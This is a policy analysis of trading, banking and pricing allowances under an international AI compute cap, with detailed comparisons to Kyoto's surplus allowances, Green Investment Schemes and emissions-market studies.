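Ash and Pastor (2023), in *Not So Clear*, object more basically to Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's assumption that the market reduced emissions by the same percentage at every facility. (Pastor was also one of Cushing's co-authors.) Suppose a plant in a poor area emits 100 tonnes and one in a rich area emits 50. A 10% cut at both narrows the gap from 50 tonnes to 45. If the plant in the poor area had bought permits while the other made all the cuts, the gap would have widened, but a model with a single percentage could not show it. The campaigners' complaint is that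 plants respond differently. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng did let the percentage vary with a plant's size and found much the same result, but Ash and Pastor reply that size is a poor guide to who lives nearby.

Ash and Pastor also checked with state officials which facilities had been in the market. With the corrected list, the relative decline in greenhouse gases shrank from about 11 percentage points a year to under 2 and was no longer statistically significant. When they included the refineries, power stations and large emitters, the effect was close to zero for every pollutant. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng had reported that adding these facilities did not change their main findings.

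Ash and Pastor call the question unsettled, and that seems right. They don't show that the market widened the gap. Sheriff (2024), in *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program and the Equity of Air Toxic Releases*, tested more directly whether plants upwind of minority communities had behaved differently, and found a relative improvement in toxic emissions for those communities.

Deschenes and Weber help to explain why a market may have little effect on who suffers from pollution. They studied a market for nitrogen oxides that covered power stations in the eastern United States from 2003 to 2008, and estimated each generating unit's response separately. Some units increased their emissions, but the market reduced total emissions by 28%. It cost about a sixth as much as making every coal unit cut by the same percentage would have, while the air quality benefits were similar in size and similarly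 distributed across demographic groups. The benefits were similar because the market moved the cuts to the plants where they were cheapest, and the cost of cutting pollution at a plant had little to do with how much harm that pollution did.

The users who would pay most for another unit of compute may also be the ones who would create the most risk with it, because the developers closest to building the most powerful systems may have both the most to gain and the most dangerous plans. But banks and hospitals with ordinary uses for AI might bid just as much.

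## Whether selling unused allowances would loosen a compute cap

If a seller would otherwise have used its allowances, selling them only changes who runs the compute. Selling allowances that would have gone unused also increases total compute use. Critics of Kyoto's hot air objected mainly to the equivalent increase in emissions.

Suppose a treaty allows countries A and B 50 units of compute each, but A needs 90 and B needs only 10. Without trade, A uses 50 and B uses 10, for a total of 60. With trade, B sells its 40 spare units to A, and total use rises by two thirds to 100, which is still within the cap.

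With more countries, the increase equals the allowances that would have stayed idle or the demand that the treaty would have left unmet, whichever is smaller.

increase = min(total surplus, total shortfall)

In the example, the number of unused allowances and the demand for them are both 40. Kyoto's surplus was about 12 billion tonnes, but governments had little use for it because only nine participating countries emitted more than their targets. A tight compute cap would probably produce both plenty of unused allowances and plenty of demand for them.

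### Setting a lower cap

Defenders of trading can reply that the parties agreed to 100 units, so they have no complaint when use reaches 100. If they wanted 60, they should have written 60 into the treaty. Suppose the treaty does set the cap at 60 and gives each country 30. B uses 10 and sells 20 to A, which uses 50. Total use is 60, the same as under the higher cap without trade. The only difference is that A now pays B for 20 of the units it uses.

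The lower cap is also more dependable, because a ban on trade holds use down only while some members can't use their full allowances. If B grows richer and needs 50 units instead of 10, total use under the 100-unit cap rises from 60 to 100 without any sales, while under the tradable 60-unit cap it stays at 60.

The strength of this reply depends partly on how the parties chose the total of 100 units. If they judged that the world could safely run 100 units, they have no reason to object when all 100 are used. But if they added up the shares each government would accept, nobody judged that total to be safe.

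They would also have to predict how many allowances would go unused, and early forecasts of Russia and Ukraine's surplus varied enormously. A would have to agree to pay for compute it could have had for free under the higher cap. If the surplus was B's reward for joining, as some economists saw Russia's, a lower cap would take back part of it.

### Who would hold the surplus

Almost every country's share of the world's AI compute is smaller than its share of the world's population. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union at 5%. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 30 countries had public cloud sites offering GPUs.

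Figures for smaller holders are rougher. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of data centres and estimated how much electricity the AI-oriented ones use. Their estimates imply that the United Kingdom had about 0.5% of the total in 2024 and India probably under 2%. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), reports that Kyrgyzstan has 5 megawatts of data centres. Even if all of that capacity ran AI, it would be under 0.04% of the world's AI capacity in 2024.

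The table compares these shares with three ways of dividing a cap of 100 units. It assumes that the cap equals current world use and that every country wants at least what it has now.

| | Present share | By population | Equal share for each of 193 states | Half by present share, half by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4 | 0.5 | 38 |
| China | 10 | 17 | 0.5 | 14 |
| European Union | 5 | 5.5 | 14 | 5 |
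| India | under 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 9 to 10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Kyrgyzstan | under 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.5 | about 0.05 |
| World use without trade | 100 | 32 at most | 19 at most | 66 at most |

Dividing allowances by present share creates no surplus at first. Under the population rule, the United States loses 68 units, and if other countries can't yet use more than they have now, world use falls to 32 or less. Trade would bring use back to 100, at least triple the level without trade. India would hold about a quarter of the spare allowances. Equal shares per state would move most of the surplus to small countries, and Tuvalu would get as many allowances as India.

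However, the 32 is not a realistic alternative, because the United States would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that cut its compute by 94%. A population rule could probably be adopted only if the United States can buy allowances back, and then the fair comparison is with whatever treaty it would have signed instead, or with no treaty.

China's share is the least certain of the large shares. Epoch AI put it at 15% in May 2025, based on the performance of known GPU clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from about 11% and assumes 15% by 2031, while the announced plans in Xie and colleagues' inventory would give China only 5% in 2030. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so little is public.

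Sources even disagree about South Korea. Xie and colleagues group it with the United States and China at the core of AI electricity use in 2024, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy know of no major AI chip site operating there (*The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

All these shares count chips by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. If a treaty counted chips by their owner's home country instead, some host countries would have a larger surplus on paper, because foreign-owned data centres on their soil would no longer use up their allowances.

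### Whether poor countries could fill their own shares

Lokshin's July 2026 paper contains the first formal model of international trade in computing. For each of 85 countries, Lokshin estimates what computing costs to produce, then adds costs for slow connections and for buyers' distrust of the country where the machines are.

Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the production cost, and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest of the 85 countries, yet foreign companies have invested almost nothing in data centres there. The developing countries that attract the most investment, Malaysia, India and Brazil, have middling costs.

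Distrust from buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is enough to eliminate nearly all the poorer producers' potential exports. Higher borrowing costs also put local operators at a disadvantage. An operator that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than the big cloud companies spends an extra $0.29 per GPU-hour, about four times the difference between the highest and lowest electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

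The model covers exports, but a country could also use its share for its own computing. The poorest countries have little demand for computing so far. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that lower-middle-income countries bought 2% of American cloud exports in 2023 and low-income countries almost none.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has about 1.4% of the world's people, so allocating allowances by population would let it use about 234,000 of them. The chips alone would cost more than $7 billion at 2025 prices, and running them would take about 230 megawatts of reliable power. On this evidence, low-income countries are very unlikely to use a population-based share soon.

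Middle-income countries could use some of their allowances. Xie and colleagues project that electricity use by AI data centres will grow almost tenfold in India and eightfold in Malaysia between 2024 and 2030. India, with 18% of the world's population, would still have no more than about 3% of world capacity.

A single project can turn a small country from a seller of allowances into a buyer. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment. Even if each is no faster than an H100, together they would have about eight times the compute Armenia would be allotted under a population rule at present world capacity, so it would have to buy allowances.

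Lokshin's model has no cap. Under a cap, American companies that ran out of allowances at home and couldn't buy more would have a reason to use Kyrgyzstan's idle allowances by building there. They might accept the distrust and the extra cost. Total use would then gradually rise from 60 towards 100 despite the ban on trade, unless the treaty counted rented compute against the customer's country.

But building abroad takes years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled data-centre finances and found that getting a site running quickly matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. A ban on selling would therefore hold total use down for a time, and would do so longest where power and finance are hardest to get.

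### A surplus from never having built

Russia and Ukraine had spare allowances because their emissions had fallen sharply from a high level, whereas most countries with spare compute allowances would have them because they never built much computing capacity.

Countries with unused compute allowances would have a stronger claim to them, in one respect, than countries with surplus Kyoto allowances had. Kyoto's allocations rewarded past pollution, whereas a population rule gives each person an equal claim, and a country that has never used its share has taken nothing from anyone else's. Some countries might also have built more computing capacity if others had let them. The US AI Diffusion Rule, had it taken effect, would have limited chip imports by more than 120 countries, and the US would then have had little basis for arguing that they deserved few allowances because they had few chips.

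In another respect, Russia had a better claim to sell its surplus than a country with unused compute allowances would have. Russia's factory closures did cut its emissions, whatever the reason for them, while a country that never had any data centres has not reduced anything.

Neither argument changes the sale's effect on total use. B may have a strong claim to its 40 units, but total use still rises from 60 to 100 when A buys and uses them. Parties that accept B's claim but want total use to stay at 60 could buy the 40 units from B and cancel them.

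### Surpluses created by mistake

Kyoto's base year came 18 years before its first commitment period, and emissions in Eastern Europe collapsed in between, which left countries there with surplus allowances. An old base year would create a shortage of compute allowances because compute is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, allowances equal to each country's use two years earlier would cover only about 9% of present use, and nearly every country would be short.

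Negotiators would more likely apply each country's base-year share to a new total, which can create a surplus without any collapse. Xie and colleagues project that AI data centres worldwide will use about 4.4 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, but that use will grow by only 67% in the Netherlands and 58% in Singapore. If a treaty divided the 2030 total according to 2024 shares, both countries would have more than 60% of their allowances to spare, even though their use had grown. Britain, where they project a 28-fold increase, would have far too few allowances.

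Allowances could also go unused if negotiators overestimate growth. Suppose they expect total capacity to keep growing 3.3-fold a year and issue allowances for three years ahead, at 36 times the present total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity slowed to that rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and more than half of the allowances would go unused. Such a slowdown is quite possible, since CNAS (2026) reports that chip supply already limits how fast companies can build and that new factories take years.

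If allocations followed national building plans, governments would have a reason to announce projects that might never open. The four largest campuses in Xie and colleagues' projection for 2030 are all American and account for 10.1 of the world's 48.5 gigawatts. If a treaty issued allowances for these campuses and nobody built them, the United States would hold a surplus four times as large as China's projected capacity.

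A surplus can also be false, because a government could leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, run them in secret, and sell the allowances they should have used. Total use would then exceed the cap even though every account in the registry balanced. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

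### Old allowances and better algorithms

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whether a power station emits it this year or in three years, but a unit of compute becomes more useful over time. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an allowance that is enough to train one such model at the start will be enough to train 22 after three years. The 40 units that B sells in the third year could then do as much as 880 units at the start.

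Better algorithms could also enlarge the surplus. If the compute needed to run models fell at the same rate, B would need less than half a unit for the services that used to take 10, and it would have more than 49 units to sell. Greater efficiency enlarged the post-Soviet surplus in much the same way. B might instead use the spare allowances to run more AI.

A treaty can respond by lowering the cap every year or by slowing the improvement. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, partly for this reason.

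### Saving allowances for later

Suppose B saves its 40 spare units every year for five years and then sells all 200 to A. During those five years, the two countries together use 60 units a year. In the sixth year they may use 300, their usual allowance of 100 plus the 200 that B saved. If they do, they average 100 a year over the six years, which keeps them within the cap.

Warming depends mainly on the total greenhouse gases that countries have emitted over time, so average emissions matter most. Kyoto's carry-over risked delaying cuts by letting countries meet later targets with old allowances, and governments later restricted it. For compute, the peak matters too. Use in the sixth year is five times that in the fifth, and A could put the extra units into one very large training run if the treaty had no per-run threshold.

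A country with chips for 90 units of compute can't use 290, however many allowances it holds. To use the extra allowances, country A would have to buy more chips, which are scarce, and find power for them. Other governments would probably notice a building programme of that size.

The jump could come much faster if companies already had the chips. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading AI developers were not using most of the world's AI compute. A cap like Christoph's would cover only high-stakes training, so a company could run any number of chips for everyday AI services without allowances. It could then use its saved allowances to switch those chips to training within days or weeks. A cap that covers fewer uses leaves more chips available for such a switch.

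### The "dry tinder" argument

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026, describes a related danger in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, governments hold back AI software from about 2030 while companies keep building chips. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

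Forethought, a research group, calls these chips dry tinder because, if the deal broke down, AI systems could use all of them to improve AI software. Each improvement would speed up the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times as fast. At that rate, 100 times as much compute in 2033 would make it 5², or 25, times as fast, and 10,000 times as much in 2040 would make it 5⁴, or 625, times as fast. What would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. These figures extend one rough estimate over a 10,000-fold increase, so they are better evidence that the process would speed up than of how long it would take.

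Plan A answers that the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Forethought doubts that either would detect cheating in time or strike quickly enough. It doubts most that either would strike at all, since both countries would lose most of their economies. It leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software advance slowly, because governments can easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. It isn't sure which approach is safer, and it accepts that scaling up hardware may make AI easier to align.

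The argument is about chips, and much of it does not apply to saved allowances. A government that breaks the treaty doesn't need allowances, so a stock of them does not increase what it can do in secret. The parties could also cancel saved allowances without damaging any data centres, although a holder that had paid for them would oppose this.

Selling idle allowances for installed chips has a different effect, because the buyer then has more chips. By the same fivefold rule, going from 60 units to 100 would make an intelligence explosion about 1.4 times as fast. A's own rise from 50 to 90 would make an explosion in A about 1.5 times as fast. Under the population rule, going from 32 to 100 would make an explosion about 2.2 times as fast. All three increases are small compared with Plan A's factor of 25. Forethought also worries about how many companies and countries could start an explosion,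 and sales to a few large buyers might limit that number.

Saved allowances could still encourage companies to stockpile chips. A company that holds five years' worth of allowances has a lawful reason to build the chips to use them. If the cap counts only operations, the company can build those chips early and leave them switched off. Under Plan A, countries similarly keep some compute in "cold storage" at the levels they had before the deal, about 80% of it American. An owner with both stored chips and saved allowances could suddenly use much more compute without breaking the treaty or waiting for a factory to make more chips. A cap on installed chips would prevent this if it counted the stored ones and did not let anyone save allowances from year to year.

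## How much sellers earned from Kyoto allowances, and what compute might pay

The former communist countries had billions of surplus assigned amount units (AAUs) but earned fairly little from them. Multiplying the sales Point Carbon counted by its price estimates gives receipts of about €2.3 to €3.3 billion.

| Year | AAUs sold (millions) | Price per AAU | Receipts (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
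| 2008 and 2010 together | 86 | €7 to €14 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 2009 | 140 | about €10 | 1.4 |
| 2011 | 68 | €4 to €10 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2012, to September | 20 | €2 to €3 | about 0.05 |
| Total | 314 | | 2.3 to 3.3 |

Most contracts were confidential, so the prices are rough, but they can be checked against World Bank data for 2009. The bank counted AAUs under "other allowances", along with permits worth $2.2 billion from a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, according to *「炭素市場の現状と傾向2011」の概要* (2011), a summary by Japan's environment ministry (環境省). The ministry's table puts the whole category at $4.3 billion, which leaves at most $2.1 billion for AAUs. That is close to the €1.4 billion in this report's table, which was worth almost $2 billion at the time.

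### Forecasts and receipts

Before 2001, economists expected AAUs to sell for much more than they eventually did. Assuming free trade among industrialised countries, some models put the price near $100 per tonne of carbon, or about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 1990 dollars. That is roughly $45 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2009 dollars. An AAU sold for about a third of that in 2009 and about a twentieth in mid-2012.

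The shortfall in revenue was larger still. At $27 a tonne, the surplus that Victor and colleagues forecast for Russia and Ukraine would have earned the two countries between $1.2 billion and $112 billion over five years, depending on the scenario. Yet Russia sold no AAUs and Ukraine's 47 million brought in perhaps €470 million, less than even the lowest figure. (Project credits earned more money in both countries.)

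The loss of the United States as a buyer explains part of the gap. Grubb lists five studies that estimated how this loss affected the price. In four of them the price fell by 55 to 84%, to between $5 and $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and in the fifth it fell close to zero.

The first deals, in autumn 2008, were at about €14, although a competitive market with so many spare allowances and so few buyers should have produced a price of zero. The 2009 price of €10 wasn't far below that of other carbon units. World Coal's *Global carbon market grew by 68% in 2009* gives an average of €12.89 for an EU allowance and €11.80 for a resold credit from the Clean Development Mechanism.

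The competitive models were wrong partly because governments were choosy about sellers, as Grubb had expected. Their reluctance kept the price up and also reduced the volume sold. Canadian campaigners objected to paying Russia for doing nothing, and Japan had a long territorial dispute with Russia. Each AAU deal took months to negotiate and there was no real resale market, so a seller with a billion spare units could not simply undercut everyone else.

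The price of AAUs eventually collapsed. Recession reduced emissions, and European governments short of money put off their purchases. In the first seven months of 2012, the number of Joint Implementation credits in existence rose by about 60%, which some traders blamed for falling prices across the Kyoto markets.

### Holding back supply

In 1984 the economist Robert Hahn modeled a permit market with a trader large enough to move the price. Such a trader offers fewer permits than it could spare if it is selling, to raise the price, and buys fewer than it otherwise would if it is buying, to lower it. In Hahn's model the market reaches the lowest total cost only if the large trader starts with exactly as many permits as it will use, because it then has no reason to trade.

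Suppose the price of an allowance is 60 minus the number on sale, and sellers have 80 spare allowances that are worthless to them unless sold. If they offer all 80, the price is zero. A single owner of all 80 would offer only 30, sell them at a price of 30 each and earn 900, the most that anyone can earn in this market.

Two owners could agree to offer 15 each and earn 450 apiece. But if one broke the agreement and offered 22, the price would fall to 23, and that owner would earn 506 while the other earned 345.

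Russia and Ukraine were in roughly this position. Grubb reports a 2001 model by Criqui and Kitous in which the former communist countries would earn most by selling only 20% of their surplus, at about $5 to $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide, for somewhat over $2 billion a year. Other models gave different figures but also implied that the sellers should withhold a substantial part. Grubb doubted that the countries about to join the EU would cooperate in withholding allowances, and thought the outcome depended on whether Russia and Ukraine did. If they competed, Russia might hold back its allowances to support the price while its rivals took the revenue.

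Something like that happened, though probably not by design. Russia withheld its entire surplus, but Point Carbon attributes this to domestic politics. New EU members made around 85% of the sales, and there is little sign that they coordinated.

In the model, the sellers' best strategy was to sell about 20% of the surplus, which would have earned them more than $10 billion over five years. They sold about 2% and earned less than half that amount. Together they may well have sold too few AAUs to maximise their revenue, but it is hard to be sure because demand was lower than the model assumed, after Canada left Kyoto and the recession reduced what the other buyers needed.

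A seller could also have had a good reason to wait, at least until governments restricted the use of saved AAUs in 2012.

### How a Green Investment Scheme worked

Russian officials suggested spending AAU revenue on environmental projects before the protocol's rules were complete. According to Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues, these Green Investment Schemes aimed to protect the climate integrity of trade in surplus AAUs. The schemes also made it easier for buyers to defend their purchases at home. Grubb thought they would help sellers too, because having to find suitable projects would slow sales and so support the price.

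The protocol did not require a scheme or set rules for one. The buyer and seller wrote the terms into their contract. The seller's government then paid the revenue into a fund reserved for environmental spending and chose projects that met the agreed criteria.

Aldrich and Koerner distinguish "hard" greening from "soft". Hard greening funds projects with measurable emission cuts, sometimes with a target of cutting one tonne for every AAU sold. Estonia's list included district heating networks, boiler houses, factories and public transport. Soft greening funds measures whose emission cuts nobody can calculate precisely, such as loan guarantees or incentives for customers to save energy.

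The buyers had different standards. Russian, Japanese, Canadian and European researchers, whose joint work Grubb summarises, expected EU governments to insist on measurable emissions cuts that would not have happened without the money. Japan was willing to let investors decide how green a project had to be.

Checking the projects was the weak point. Each pair of governments decided how to monitor them and who would verify the results. The UN's public log did not record what the seller had promised, so a Japanese taxpayer could not use it to find out what the money had achieved.

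How much a scheme could cut emissions depended heavily on the price:

tonnes cut per AAU = revenue spent per AAU ÷ cost of cutting a tonne.

If insulating homes costs €50 for each tonne of emissions it saves, an AAU sold for €10 pays for a fifth of a tonne, and one sold for €2 pays for a twenty-fifth. A subsidy can save more than this if it persuades homeowners to add their own money, or less if they would have insulated anyway. By 2012 some sellers were telling Point Carbon that prices were nearly too low for credible greening, and some refused to sell.

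Aldrich and Koerner conclude that AAU trades encouraged projects to cut emissions but did not always reduce them by a tonne for each unit sold. Even a real cut could be undone, because insulation that reduced the selling country's emissions left its government with another spare AAU, which someone could later use to emit more.

### What individual sellers got

The receipts below combine the volumes sold with market prices, except for Slovakia, whose price became public.

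| Seller | AAUs sold (millions) | Price per AAU | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | about 104 | €6 to €10 | €0.6 to €1.0 billion |
| Estonia | 73 | €4 to €10 | €0.3 to €0.7 billion |
| Ukraine | 47 | about €10 | €0.5 billion |
| Slovakia, sale to Interblue | 15 | €5.05 | €76 million |
| Russia | 0 | none | none |

The Czech Republic was the largest seller, with a third of all AAUs sold, and used its revenue mainly to subsidise home insulation. Its government had limited sales to 100 million AAUs, but raised the limit to 120 million in 2012, when it sold 12.5 million to a Japanese company.

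Estonia has about 1.3 million people, so its sales were worth between €220 and €550 per resident. A small country with a willing government could therefore earn a noticeable sum, even in a market with far too many allowances.

Slovakia got a poor price for its AAUs. Interblue, the new company that bought them in late 2008, resold them for at least €8 each and made at least €44 million. One trader told researchers that Poland got €10 per AAU from Ireland and the World Bank that December. At that price, Slovakia would have received €150 million, about twice what it did. The case suggests that Slovakia lost at least as much money to secrecy as to oversupply.

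Ukraine made two successful deals in 2009. Political scandals then damaged its prospects, and it lost the right to trade for five months because of irregularities in its greenhouse gas reporting. Romania and Lithuania also lost their trading rights temporarily. Ukraine cancelled deals with private firms for 150 million AAUs, which would have earned it over €1 billion if the buyers had paid 2010 prices.

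Hungary said it would spend the money from AAU sales only on hard greening, then said it might use it to deal with a budget crisis. It later went back to its first position, but according to Aldrich and Koerner, the changes had already damaged its reputation for selling high-quality AAUs. Meanwhile, Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania had sold AAUs before they finished setting up the systems to run their schemes.

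### What compute allowances might pay

Countries would earn little from selling compute allowances if the treaty issued more than anyone wanted to use, because the price would tend to fall to zero, as with AAUs. In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, when companies couldn't save allowances for the next phase, oversupply cut the price from about €30 to almost zero.

If the cap equaled the world's present compute use, the price of allowances would also start near zero, whichever countries got them, because there would be just enough to meet demand. The price would rise once companies wanted to run more compute than the cap allowed, which would take months at recent growth rates. If the cap rose faster than demand, the price would stay near zero.

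The price of an allowance is also different from the rent of a chip. Rent has to cover the chip, its electricity, the building and the staff. An allowance is worth only what is left after these costs:

allowance price = rent under the cap − cost of supplying the compute.

If supplying an hour on an H100 costs $2 and a cap raises the rent to $2.50, the right to run the chip for that hour is worth 50 cents. This is true only if the cap is what limits supply. If a shortage of chips limits it instead, rents may be just as high, but the extra money goes to the companies that make or own the chips, and the allowances are worth nothing.

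The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites Federico Bandi's estimate that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 provide services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. Spread over Stanford HAI's count of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, that is about $2.90 to $8.70 per H100-hour. This value includes the cost of the chips and power, so an allowance would normally be worth only part of it.

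Under a cap set at present world capacity, with allowances divided by population, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, would hold allowances for about 234,000 H100s. If demand had grown enough for the cap to restrict use, and the country sold all its allowances for a year to buyers who ran the chips continuously, it would be selling about 2 billion chip-hours.

| | Low | Middle | High |
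|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per H100-hour | $0.05 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Annual revenue | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Revenue per resident | about $1 | about $9 | about $36 |
| What American buyers would pay all sellers | $5 billion | $51 billion | $204 billion |

These prices are assumptions, not forecasts. The low price would fit a cap that barely restricts anyone. The middle price is about a sixth of the lower estimate of what an hour of compute is worth. The high price would hold only if the cap made compute much scarcer than it is now.

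At the middle price, the country would earn in one year roughly what the Czech Republic earned from all its AAUs. But the country has about ten times as many people, so it would earn about a tenth as much per person.

The last row assumes that Americans buy back the 68% of world compute they would lose under a population rule. The high price may be the hardest to collect, because a government that had to let $204 billion a year leave the country might refuse the treaty, demand a larger allocation or attach conditions to the money. Grubb expected similar political resistance to far smaller Kyoto transfers.

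### Where compute futures stand

Compute does not yet have a regulated exchange price that a treaty could use as a guide. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago and New York, hopes to provide one. A futures contract lets two parties fix a price now for something at a later date. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), one contract would track the rental price of an H100 chip and the other would track that of the newer B200. Each would cover 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and traders could choose any month up to three years ahead.

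The contracts would settle in cash. A company that buys one at $3.00 per hour receives $365 if the index ends at $3.50. The payment offsets the higher rent the company pays for a chip that month.

CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that it would not have regulatory approval in time. On 4 November the company agreed to delay another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is now unlikely before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times.

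The CFTC worries mainly about whether the underlying prices can be trusted. Companies mostly negotiate rents in private, and prices vary widely with the provider, the region and the type of contract. A few dominant suppliers may also be able to influence prices. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, told the regulator that an index based on short-term rentals would be cheap to manipulate because so few trades set the price.

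According to CME Group's announcement, the trading firm DRW backs the index provider, Silicon Data. DRW also plans to trade the contracts itself. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the regulator had received more than 100 responses by late October. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, has questioned why the review is taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product.

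Even a reliable futures price would only show what it costs to rent compute. To work out what allowances were worth, a government would have to subtract the cost of supplying that compute, which companies rarely publish. Allowances also differ from computing time because a treaty could let countries save unused ones, whereas 金融界 notes that nobody can store an idle hour of computing for later sale.

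Governments trading compute allowances could easily end up with a market as opaque as the one the CFTC is worried about. The AAU market was that opaque, and a poorly informed government can lose money in such a market, as Slovakia did.

### Few buyers and many poor sellers

Competition among sellers could keep the price low even under a tight cap. In the earlier example, a single seller earned 900 from 80 spare allowances. If the 80 were divided among several countries, and each sold the amount that earned it the most given what the others sold, two countries would earn 800 in total, ten would earn about 300, and fifty would earn about 70. Poor countries would lose most of the potential revenue because so many of them would be selling.

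Some sellers might be large, though. If allowances were allocated by population, India would hold about a quarter of the spare ones, so it could raise the price by withholding some, much as Russia could have done. India might eventually stop doing this, because it would lose sales while smaller sellers got the higher price without giving up any.

A joint sales office could solve this problem in principle. Grubb doubted that even China, India and Brazil could cooperate well enough to raise the price of Kyoto project credits. Their interests might differ even more over compute. China would have spare allowances at first under a population rule, but it is building data centres quickly and could soon want to buy allowances rather than sell them.

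Sellers would earn less if they faced a single large buyer. Suppose they have only 40 spare allowances, so that competing buyers would pay 20 for each, or 800 in total. A single government buying them all could offer each country almost nothing, because a country that refused would be left with allowances that became worthless when they expired.

The United States would be by far the largest buyer under a population rule, so if Washington bought for the whole country, it could probably dictate the price. If American companies bought separately, they would bid against each other, but they might not compete very hard because five of them own most of the world's AI compute. Rivalry between governments could help the sellers more. If China also began to run short, it and the United States might each pay extra to keep allowances away from the other.

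## Rules that limit what can be sold, bought or saved

Conditional trade in compute allowances is a middle course between free trade and a ban. Kyoto's negotiators set conditions on trade from the start and tightened them in 2012, when the size of the surplus was clear. A compute treaty could copy some of their rules, but at least one would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Kyoto's original conditions

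The protocol allowed trade only as a supplement to domestic action. According to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), a draft guide by the UN climate secretariat, governments had to meet their targets "primarily through national measures", which set no numerical limit. In 1999 the European Union proposed ceilings on purchases and sales, expressed as numbers, but the United States, Japan, Russia and others opposed them. The Marrakesh Accords asked only that domestic action be a significant element of each country's effort, a condition almost any government could claim to meet.

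A compute treaty could set a numerical limit on purchases. Suppose again that countries A and B have 50 units each, A needs 90 and B needs 10. If A may buy only half of its shortfall, it buys 20 units and uses 70, so total use is 80 instead of 100. B loses half its sales, and 20 units that A would have paid for stand idle. A can also evade the limit easily, because it reports its own needs. If it claims to need 130 units, half of its shortfall is 40, and it can buy all the units it actually needs.

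The European Union avoided that problem in the 2040 climate target it agreed in December 2025. The target is a 90% cut from 1990 emissions, and foreign credits may supply at most 5 percentage points of it. Because the limit is a percentage of 1990 emissions, it doesn't depend on a forecast.

The case for requiring domestic action is weaker for compute than for emissions. Cutting emissions at home may lead a country to develop cleaner technology that others can use, but cutting compute mostly means doing less computing. For compute, a better reason to limit purchases is to keep the buyer from growing too large.

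The commitment period reserve guarded against overselling by requiring each government to keep a minimum stock of AAUs. A country whose emissions were close to its allocation could sell at most a tenth of that allocation. Russia could sell its surplus because the rule considered only whether the seller would still comply after the sale, not why it had spare units.

A one-year version for compute, based on each country's latest use, would make B keep 10 units and let it sell the other 40. It would not even reliably prevent overselling, because compute grows much faster than emissions. A country that kept enough allowances for last year's use could be badly short once a new data centre opened. To prevent that, the reserve would have to cover chips on order as well as those already running.

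### What governments changed in Doha

According to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*, the surplus was so big by 2012 that countries with targets could do nothing about their emissions until 2026 and still comply on paper. African governments, small island states and Brazil wanted strict limits on its use. Poland opposed any limit, and for three years this kept the European Union from agreeing on a position. EU members reached a compromise on the tenth day of the two-week climate conference in Doha, and the conference adopted something very close to it.

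Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, sets out the rules for the second commitment period, 2013 to 2020:

- A government could carry over all its unused AAUs, but they went into a separate reserve account.
- It could use its own old AAUs without a numerical limit, but only for emissions above its new allocation. It couldn't sell its new units and comply with old ones.
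- It could buy old AAUs from other governments, up to 2% of its own allocation for the first period. A country that had received 450,000 AAUs could buy 9,000.
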